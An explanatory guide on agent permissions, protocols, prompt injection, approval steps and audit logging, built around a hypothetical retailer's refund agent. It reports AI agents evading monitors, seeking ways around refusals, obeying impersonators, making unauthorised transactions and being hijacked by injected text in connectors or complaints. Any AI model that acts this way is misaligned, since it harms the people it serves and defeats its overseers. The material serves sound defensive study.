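If an employee may refund up to $500 and the agent up to $100, a vendor that reads both names in the token can limit the agent to $100 even when it acts for that employee. The vendor has to write that rule itself, because the token only supplies the names. The Model Context Protocol's core rules do not list token exchange among the standards they build on, so the retailer should ask whether its vendor supports token exchange.

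Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a legal counterpart in which a customer could authorise an agent to use the customer's existing account privileges, within limits and until the customer revoked the authority. A vendor could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met verifiable standards for security, auditing and revocation. Their economic model favours this over giving either side complete control, though they present its simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of any real dispute. Vendors would need a reliable way to recognise a certified agent.

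### Recognising an agent by its signature

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signed web requests. It is useful when an agent operates an application through its screen, because the vendor may not receive an access token. Meunier and Major (2026) published the current working draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in September.

The firm behind the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The vendor fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature and can then allow, limit or block requests that include the address. Anyone can copy the browser name that an agent sends, but forging the signature requires the private key.

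A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the customer authorised the request. A signature would address Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself, but it would not meet Amazon's demand to decide which agents may shop on its site.

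The signature may also cover less than a vendor expects. At minimum, it covers only the website's name and the address of the agent's key, so someone who captured the request could reuse the signature on another page of the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The amount of a refund is usually in the body of the request, which the signature does not protect unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the contents. A records vendor that relies on signatures for refunds should require a digest.

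### The duties under each protocol

| Protocol | Customer | Agent host | Application vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Consents, and revokes access it no longer wants | Requests a suitable scope and keeps tokens safe | Runs or chooses the authorisation server, defines the scope and checks tokens |
| Model Context Protocol | Reviews requests for consent | Names the connector, obtains consent and protects tokens | If it runs the connector, rejects tokens meant for others and never forwards the host's |
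| Agent2Agent | Decides what work the agent may hand over | Reads the Agent Card and authenticates to the other agent | If it offers an agent, publishes the card and checks each caller |
| Web Bot Auth | None | Signs requests and publishes its keys | Verifies signatures and sets its own rules for admission |

None of these protocols assigns liability. They govern the messages that programs exchange, and a firm can follow them all and still let an agent pay the wrong customer. If the host breaks a protocol, that might help the retailer argue that the host was careless, but any right to compensation has to come from a contract or the law. The protocols don't give the model provider duties of its own unless it also runs the host or the connector.

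The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how such standards could fit together. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how to link its actions to a person's approval.

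The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first stage will give little help to a vendor deciding whether to admit a stranger's agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November 10 conference talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. A company connecting an agent in December 2026 cannot yet rely on a finished NIST guide from this project.

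### How permissions fail

The most common mistake is giving an agent more access than its task requires. The NSA gives the example of a connector for GitHub, where programmers store code. Users gave the connector blanket access to act for them, which could include reading and writing in both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private code into a public repository. Permission to read private code and permission to publish are each reasonable for many tasks, but together they make such a leak possible.

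An agent that works in an employee's logged-in session has all of that employee's rights, regardless of its OAuth scope. If a manager connects the retailer's agent, the agent may be able to export the customer list or create new users, although its task requires neither. A separate login with a restricted role fixes this, if the vendor offers one.

Tokens held by an outside firm create a risk that the customer can't see. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from Drift, a website chat agent owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence team dated the thefts from about August 8 to at least August 18 and said more than 700 organisations might be affected. The thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems.

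Salesloft said an intruder had entered its GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken customers' OAuth tokens. The intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software, because the tokens were valid. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on August 20. Each affected company had protected its own passwords but still depended on Salesloft to guard its tokens. Short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the intruder could not also obtain the refresh tokens or other credentials needed to replace them.

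Attackers can also misuse a program's rights without stealing its token, by tricking the program into acting for them. Security engineers call a trusted program tricked this way a "confused deputy". The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes one version, in which a connector uses a single identity with the vendor for every host it serves. An employee approves the connector once, and the vendor's site stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious program with the connector and sends the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the vendor's site finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The connector then sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. To prevent this, the connector must ask the employee to approve each new program before contacting the vendor.

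Prompt injection can produce the same result even when every token check succeeds. In a demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers added a malicious connector to a host that already had a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious connector first showed a harmless description of its functions, but after its second use it switched to one that led the host to disclose the user's WhatsApp messages. A complaint containing hidden instructions could likewise lead the retailer's agent to issue a refund that its token permits.

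In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual computers, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or were deceived by someone impersonating the owner. The agents had almost no restrictions and the researchers were trying to make them fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-configured business system. But they show why a display name in a chat shouldn't be enough to authorise a refund.

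### Limits for the retailer's agent

The retailer's agent needs to read complaints, issue small refunds and merge duplicate records. The limits below are an invented example of how to turn that job into permissions.

| Action | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open complaints, and the orders and customer records linked to them | No bulk export |
| Refund | Pay money back to the original payment method | $100 per order and $800 per day |
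| Merge | Combine records with the same email address and date of birth | 50 merges per day, with the originals kept for 30 days |
| Administer | Nothing | No deletions, new users or changes to its own limits |

OAuth labels alone can't express most detailed limits, such as a $100 cap on the refunds an agent can issue. A label such as "refunds:create" normally allows refunds of any size, so the vendor's application has to check the amount. A newer OAuth extension lets a request include details such as a sum of money, but the Model Context Protocol's core rules don't list it. The cap should apply to the total refunded on each order, or the agent could send $80 twice.

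In the original accident, the agent sent 300 mistaken refunds of $80 and wrongly merged 1,200 records, which cost $30 each to repair. The per-order limit would not have stopped any of those refunds. It protects against oversized refunds, such as typing $8,000 instead of $80. The daily limits would have reduced the loss by allowing only ten $80 refunds and 50 merges a day.

If mistakes use up the whole allowance every day, the loss grows by $800 in refunds and $1,500 in repairs, or $2,300 a day. The agent reaches the original 1,200 bad merges on day 24, after which only the refunds add to the loss, and the original 300 refunds on day 30:

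| Days before someone stops the agent | Mistaken refunds | Repairs | Total | Reduction from $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $1,500 | $2,300 | 96% |
| 5 | $4,000 | $7,500 | $11,500 | 81% |
| 10 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $23,000 | 62% |
| 30 | $24,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 | None |

The daily limits only slow the losses, and they save nothing if nobody checks the agent's work for a month. They also delay genuine refunds. If the retailer owes 40 genuine refunds of $80 on a normal day, employees will have to handle 30 of them. A per-order limit of $50 would have sent all 300 mistaken refunds to an employee, who might have caught them, but it would also have delayed every genuine $80 refund.

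The vendor should enforce these limits on every route the agent can use. If only the host enforces them, anyone who steals the token can bypass the limits by calling the connector directly. The vendor must also count the daily total per agent account rather than per token. If the host renews its token every hour and the count restarts each time, the agent could refund $19,200 in a day.

Before the agent handles real complaints, the retailer should test the controls with a small order of its own. It can try a refund above the limit through each route the agent might use, then revoke access and see how long the old token keeps working.

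## Deciding which firm guarantees safe behaviour

Refund limits reduce the cost of a mistake, but an agent that is allowed to refund $100 can still send that money to a fraudster. The retailer will so want someone to promise that the agent will use its permissions properly. The model provider, the agent host and the application vendor can each honestly promise only part of that.

### Why no firm can promise the whole

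The model provider tests its model without knowing where customers will use it, and the setting can greatly affect how the model performs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its offices. The machine lost money at first, but results there improved substantially with newer models and a second agent acting as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

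The agent host knows which functions its agent can call, but it doesn't control what the application contains. Anyone who can send the retailer a complaint can write text that the agent may read. The host also may not know which model will answer. When one of Anthropic's filters stops a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic reports that this happened in about half of one set of coding tests, but in under 10% of tests involving screens or other tools. The switch did not make attacks more likely to succeed, but a host that tests its agent should check which model produced the results.

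The vendor sees the agent's requests but not the reasoning behind them. The model provider can often examine that reasoning, but this has limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the firms that make the model, build the system and use it. They call this a "many hands" problem and doubt that requiring providers to disclose more will solve it. Even a provider that disclosed everything it knew could not tell the retailer how its model would behave in a records application the provider had never seen.

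### What each firm can do about prompt injection

Prompt injection is a good test of what each firm can guarantee, because all three can reduce the risk but none can rule it out. The model receives the employee's request, the host's standing instructions and the customer's complaint as text. It has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text, and it can make mistakes. The attacker doesn't need to know the retailer. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

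The model provider can train the model to resist hostile text. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate such text, and trains the model to ignore it while still completing the legitimate task. The model can't refuse to read complaints, because the retailer needs it to handle them. Training makes failure less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model will always resist. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

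The host can filter what reaches the model and what the model tries to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one filter looks for planted instructions in incoming material and another blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Tests of Anthropic's browser extension on two older models, Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, show that better safeguards can reduce successful attacks far more than a newer model does. An attacker program with 100 attempts in each test environment succeeded 13.8% of the time against both models. With improved safeguards, Anthropic measured success rates of 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

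The host can also separate reading from acting. One model could read the complaint and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A separate program with permission to issue refunds would receive only the form. A planted instruction could still produce a false reason, but it couldn't make the second program export the customer list. This design is less flexible, since some genuine complaints won't fit the form.

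The vendor's strongest defence is to enforce limits on its own servers, where they apply no matter what the agent has read. It can also clean the content it passes to agents by removing text that a person wouldn't see on the page and labelling the fields that outsiders wrote, though this won't catch a plausible lie in visible text.

An undo function helps with both injections and ordinary mistakes. For example, the vendor could keep the original records after a merge and hold an agent's refunds for a day before paying them. But an undo function can't reverse a leak once the data has left the system.

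OpenAI has measured how often its models try to get around a refusal, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

### Attack rates measured in 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, maintains a benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The benchmark uses attacks that people submitted to public competitions and covers harms such as stolen data and unintended payments. The table combines its results with those of other tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026.

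| Model and test | Attempts and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt per scenario, without filters specific to prompt injection | 0.1% chance of success |
| The same | 15 attempts per scenario | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| The same, screen operation only | 15 attempts per scenario | 4.1% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts per scenario, with safeguards on | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
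| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacks | Average for each query | 0.21% succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5.1, adaptive attacks on coding | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with injection filters on | 2.05% of attempts, and at least one success in 18 scenarios |

The two companies' Gray Swan tests used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the results support only a loose ranking. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to a buyer. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. The rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%.

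A model that does well on one test can also do badly on another. Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result on the Gray Swan benchmark, but an adaptive attacker, which refines its attempts in response to the model, succeeded against it far more often than against Sonnet 5. With filters and extended reasoning on, the attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.09% of attempts and in 5 of the 40 scenarios. The test was deliberately hard, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on those same scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying.

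Operating software through the screen appears riskier than using a connector. On the Gray Swan benchmark, no attack on Fable 5.1's use of tools succeeded within 15 attempts, while 4.1% of attacks through the screen did. In February, VentureBeat reported a wider gap for an older model, Opus 4.6. Attacks on its coding work failed in all 200 attempts, but a single attempt through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. A retailer that can use either route therefore has a security reason to choose the connector.

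Fixed tests also go out of date. The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test conditions had changed. Opus 5 may have been no weaker, but a host relying on the first figure would have been too confident.

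The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also found that the attacks in its browser tests could work against recent models without additional safeguards, so a host that buys only the model may not get the same protection.

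OpenAI ran a larger test on Dots, its always-on personal agents. In each of 100 simulated runs, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. A second attacker, which refined its emails after each failure, also failed in all 2,638 attempts. But human testers found weaknesses in how Dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and released Dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. It said that attacks were hard to reproduce and usually needed a complicated set-up, plus either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

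These figures describe particular versions. On November 9, Anthropic released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The retailer should ask its host for results on the version the agent uses now, and ask again when it changes.

### A low rate over thousands of actions

If each hostile text has the same chance, p, of fooling the agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n texts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of the measured rates.

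| Hostile texts the agent reads | If 0.1% succeed | If 0.21% succeed | If 2.05% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The risk of a successful attack depends on how many hostile texts the agent reads, which may be far fewer than the actions it takes. If the retailer handles 10,000 complaints a year and one in 1,000 is an attack, its agent reads ten hostile texts. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of a successful attack that year is about 1%. A host with 1,000 such customers faces 10,000 hostile texts a year and should plan for about ten successful attacks, even though each retailer can reasonably hope to avoid one.

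The formula can mislead because attempts aren't independent. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 in the adaptive coding test had had the same 2.05% chance, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 39 of them. They broke 18, with an average of about nine successes in each, and the other 22 withstood every attempt. The retailer therefore can't tell from an average whether its own set-up is one of the weak ones. If a host's customers all use similar set-ups, a text that works on one may work on many.

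Long-running agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in which the limits changed, often without anyone stating the change. The share of runs with a flagged violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten. OpenAI classed these violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as moderate and found no severe breaches. In a separate test, Dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed. The retailer should therefore state each new limit instead of expecting the agent to infer it.

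### What the firms publish

Model providers publish system cards, which report how a model performed in safety and capability tests. These cards are the most detailed public evidence available, but results under the stated test conditions do not guarantee the same results elsewhere. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A host that cites a provider's attack rate as its own safety record is making a claim that the provider did not.

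Agent hosts publish much less. The *2025 AI Agent Index* looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testers. Makers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five agents.

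The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists only four agents with published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also train the models behind them. None of the indexed agents from hosts that depend entirely on another firm's model had a comparable evaluation, although these hosts have the most need to show that the model works safely with their own tools.

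Leon Staufer, who led the index, criticised developers who "tick the AI safety box" by pointing to the underlying model while disclosing little about the agent they built on it. His team relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so some firms may have run private tests. A retailer can ask for any results before signing a contract. OpenAI's Dots evaluation, which came after the index, is an example of the agent-level testing that Staufer's team found lacking.

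A host's customers choose connectors from lists called connector directories. A listing might mean that the directory's operator tested the connector, or only that its developer completed a form and accepted some rules. The retailer should find out which, and read any disclaimer that leaves the risk with whoever installs the connector. Even a careful review covers only the version the operator examined, so the NSA's warning about later changes to approved connectors applies too. The operator could reasonably promise to review each change and remove a connector that fails, but could not promise that every complaint passing through an approved connector is harmless.

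### Whether an approval step makes the customer responsible

Many hosts ask a person to approve consequential actions. If the retailer's employee clicked "Approve" on a bad refund, the host could then argue that the retailer chose to make it. The argument is reasonable when the employee had a fair chance to spot the mistake, but repeated approval requests reduce that chance.

An agent sometimes acts without giving the employee a chance to approve the action. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications with unclear instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, both with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to ask the user first). The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The user had not authorised the remaining transactions, so an approval policy could not have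 made the user responsible for them.

A host can avoid that weakness by having its own program block every refund until a person approves it. Asking the model to decide when approval is necessary is more convenient but less dependable, and the same instruction may work differently after an upgrade. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for developers on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models. A host should retest its approval rules whenever it changes the model.

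Research on browser warnings gives some idea of how people respond when software keeps asking them to decide. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. Whether people heed a warning appears to depend on its design and subject.

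Employees may also pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing, though less so when the warning's appearance changed. An employee may take refund approvals more seriously than security warnings, but after approving 200 correct refunds, they have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

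The retailer's workload makes careful checking even harder. Checking 300 refunds at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, and checking 1,200 merges at one minute each would take 20 hours. If the retailer gives an employee half an hour for all of them, it has not set up a serious review. The host shares the blame for the result if it offers an "Approve all" button and a one-line summary.

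Some hosts now have software do much of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Code runs by default in a mode that relies on filters. OpenAI uses a second model, called Auto-review, to judge certain actions before they run. In tests with deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI found Auto-review somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. Those are good cases to send to an employee, who can ask a colleague what the instruction meant. The employee would then see fewer requests and have a reason to read each one.

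The information shown to the employee matters as much as the number of requests. The host should take the amount and recipient from the refund request itself and show them beside the original order. It should not rely on the model's summary, because planted text that misled the model could also distort the summary. The retailer can test the process by adding a few refunds it knows to be wrong, with payment disabled, and counting how many its employees reject. If they approve most of them, the approval step offers little protection and gives the host a weak basis for blaming the retailer.

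### Guarantees that each firm can keep

A useful guarantee covers something the firm controls and the retailer can check. The table applies this test to the refund agent.

| Party | Guarantee it can keep | Promise the retailer should not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It will publish attack results for each model version, with the number of attempts and the safeguards used, and give notice before withdrawing a version | The model will never obey planted text |
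| Agent host | Its program will hold every refund that needs approval, show the true amount and recipient, and stop the agent on request; it will repeat its safety tests after each model change | The agent is safe because the model did well in the provider's tests |
| Application vendor | It will enforce refund limits on every route, label text written by outsiders, delay an agent's refunds and keep original records for a stated period | Nothing stored in the application can mislead an agent |
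| Directory operator | It will state what it checked and when, review changes and remove connectors that break its rules | A listed connector is safe for every use |
| Customer (the retailer) | It will grant only the access the task needs, state changes to the agent's limits and give employees enough time to review requests | Its employees will catch every mistake |

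## Keeping records that show who did what

The retailer can hold a firm to a guarantee only if it can show what happened. If the host promised to hold every refund for approval and one went out without it, the retailer needs a record showing that the refund was requested and paid but never approved. Most firms keep some kind of audit log, a time-stamped record of actions, but they usually design it for billing, fixing faults or detecting abuse, so an investigator has to combine several of these logs to work out what happened.

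### The same merge in three logs

The model provider can log the text that the host sends and the model's reply. It usually deletes both after a limited period, often weeks, and some business customers arrange for it to store nothing. It knows which host sent the text but may not know which of the host's customers gave the instruction.

The host can log the instruction, the agent's plan, each function call, each approval and each result, but it is often hard to find out how much a particular host keeps. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, as quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), found that for many business agents it is unclear whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

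The vendor's log often contains only an action, a time and an account name. If the agent works in an employee's session, that name is the employee's. The *2025 AI Agent Index* reports that most agents do not tell third parties by default that they are AI. The vendor may therefore have nothing else to record.

Take one of the retailer's 1,200 bad merges. A father and son, both called Daniel Reyes, share an email address but have different dates of birth. The agent merges their records at about 14:03, and the three firms log it as follows:

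| Log | Entry | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 14:03:07. Received from the host: an instruction to merge duplicates and two records with the same name and email address, without dates of birth. Reply: merge 4417 and 9032 | Which company the host was serving, and whether the merge took place |
| Agent host | 14:03:09. Run 88, started by D. Osei. Fetched two records. Merged 4417 and 9032: success | What the records contained and what changed in them |
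| Application vendor | 14:02:58. D. Osei merged 9032 into 4417 | Whether Osei or an agent did it, and on what instruction |

The vendor's database held both dates of birth, but the model never received them. Either the vendor's connector left them out or the host's program trimmed them to shorten the text. The host logged only that it fetched two records, so the retailer can't tell which firm made the mistake. A saved copy of the connector's reply would show which one did. If the provider has deleted its copy of the text sent to the model by the time the son complains, the retailer also can't rule out that the model received the dates but didn't use them.

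The timestamps are misleading too. The vendor's clock is twelve seconds slow, so the merge appears to have happened nine seconds before the model requested it.

### Joining the logs

The host links the entries by creating a long random trace number when the task starts and sending it with every request. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, puts this number in a field called "traceparent", together with a shorter number for the step that made the request. If the provider and the vendor save both numbers, an investigator can find all the entries for one task and reconstruct their order even when the clocks differ.

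The vendor's log needs separate names for the employee and the agent in addition to a trace number, because the trace number doesn't identify who acted. An access token with subject and actor entries supplies both names, but the vendor has to copy them into its log.

The host should keep the employee's exact instruction, the limits in force at the time, and the version of the model that answered. For an approval, it should record who clicked, when, and what amount and recipient the screen showed. If an entry reads only "approved", nobody can judge whether the employee had a fair chance to notice a mistake.

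Synchronising every firm's clock with a common time source would fix the twelve-second error. The firms should also all record times in the same time zone, or a merge in New York may seem to happen hours before the instruction from London.

Protection against alteration matters because the firm that keeps a log may be the one at fault. One method is a hash chain. For each entry, the program computes a short code, or hash, from the entry's contents and the previous code:

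hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 50, its code and all later codes no longer match. The firm could hide the edit by recomputing the whole chain, so it should send the latest code to the retailer each day. The retailer can then detect changes to anything logged before that code. But the chain can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or reveal an action that the program never logged.

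### What the technical standards provide

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording their activity. Its AI conventions provide standard names for model calls, agent steps and function calls, so one analysis tool can read logs from several products. According to the database company Greptime (2026), recent releases added details of function calls, then calls through the Model Context Protocol, and later a distinction between an agent running inside the host's program and one running elsewhere.

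OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", meaning it is unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21. Two firms that both claim to support the conventions may therefore use different versions.

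The tutorial *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* explains that recording the text of messages is also optional. A host that leaves this off could record a model call without keeping the text that showed the missing dates of birth.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol documents where to put the trace number in a request. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that a trace can then follow one call from the host to the connector. Some products already put the number there, and the proposal behind this change documented the practice because differing field names would break the link between logs. The proposal doesn't require a connector to save the number.

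The same version removes protocol sessions, which a vendor might have used to group an agent's calls. It also begins a twelve-month phase-out of the protocol's logging feature, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. Another change to the Model Context Protocol requires the host to resend a request under a new number if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The vendor's log may then show two refund requests when the agent decided on only one, which could confuse an investigator. An operation number that stays the same across retries would make clear that both requests came from one decision and help the vendor avoid paying twice.

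Neither standard sets a retention period for the logs, specifies who may read them or protects them from alteration. The protocols also do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this clear by registering each agent to an identified legal person.

### How well people and models find the cause

Someone still has to interpret the joined logs. Researchers have tested how well AI models do this by giving them the log of a failed run and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step. "Agent" here often means one component of a larger system, such as a planner or a web searcher, so the right answer may identify the faulty component but not the firm that should pay.

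Early methods for identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step, were often wrong. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on this benchmark, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time.

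Missing information was part of the problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with records of everything each component received and produced. With the full record, a model found the step that caused the failure 30.3% of the time, compared with about 17% when it had only the outputs. Re-running the system from suspect points raised this to 33.3%. The model also had the correct answer to the original task in these tests, and without it, accuracy with the full record fell to 26.1%.

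Newer models do better, though long runs remain difficult. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on part of Who&When. In long runs, the model usually found the right agent but missed the right step almost two-thirds of the time. The long-run scores appear to come from only 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

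Checking how information passes between agents also helps identify which one caused a failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly names Braintree and Honolulu as the two American presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. The paper's method looks for the point where an agent misuses correct information rather than passing on an error it received. Across 1,228 failed runs in five groups, its accuracy averaged 66.8% in identifying the responsible agent and 57.6% in identifying the step, the best of eight methods.

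| Study | Failed runs and conditions | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | About 54% | About 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Short runs, about 9 steps | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Long runs, about 29 steps | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Magentic-One agents, natural failures | 58.6% | 31.0% |
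| Guo and colleagues | Magentic-One agents, planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The last two rows involve the same agent system, but the method found planted errors far more often than natural ones. The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs, inserted a mistake and, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, kept only the runs that failed because of it. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but inserting a mistake can leave clues that help the method find it.

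Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found clues that gave away the planted errors in two of the benchmark's agent systems. A simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs, even though it read each step in isolation. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. A firm selling an automatic investigator should therefore report its accuracy on failures that occurred naturally.

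Human experts also often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists each examined 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one of them blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. A long run took each specialist about 31 minutes. The paper concludes that a failure can have several reasonable explanations and recommends combining answers from different models.

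Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of blame. Suppose the model proposes a bad merge and the program that checks merges approves it. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until that approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. That would be the bad proposal, or the missing dates of birth behind it. The firms should agree on a definition before they commission an investigation.

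Better tools can help people too. In the user study for *AgentStepper* (2026), people with ordinary logs found a bug in 2 of 12 attempts, while people using a tool that showed each step and change did so in 6 of 10. The study had only twelve participants, none of whom had built the agents. One bug was especially hard to find because the agent received a success message for a change that never took effect, which is a reason to check the host's "success" entries against the vendor's data.

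For a records application, the data itself may be the best evidence. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays an agent's changes in simulated airline and retail service tasks to find the earliest change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final database. If the retailer had a copy of its records from before the run, it could use this method to find a harmful merge without interpreting the model's reasoning. It would still need the other logs to learn why the agent made the merge.

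Screen operation requires more evidence. *Fine-MFA* (2026) examined 270 failed runs by screen-operating agents and simulated robots, and explaining 145 of them required images as well as text. The screen runs had a median of 167 steps and 155 different images. A host may need its screenshots to explain a failure, but keeping them means storing a large amount of other people's data.

### Retention, access and privacy

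The retailer could keep two sets of records for different periods. Short entries with trace numbers, names, times, actions and approvals take little space, so it might keep them for 18 months. It might keep full messages and screenshots for 90 days, or longer if someone reports a problem. These periods are examples, and the actual ones should reflect how long mistakes take to surface and any legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's rules on logs for high-risk systems. If the vendor deletes the original records 30 days after a merge and the son complains on day 45, the log will need to show what they contained.

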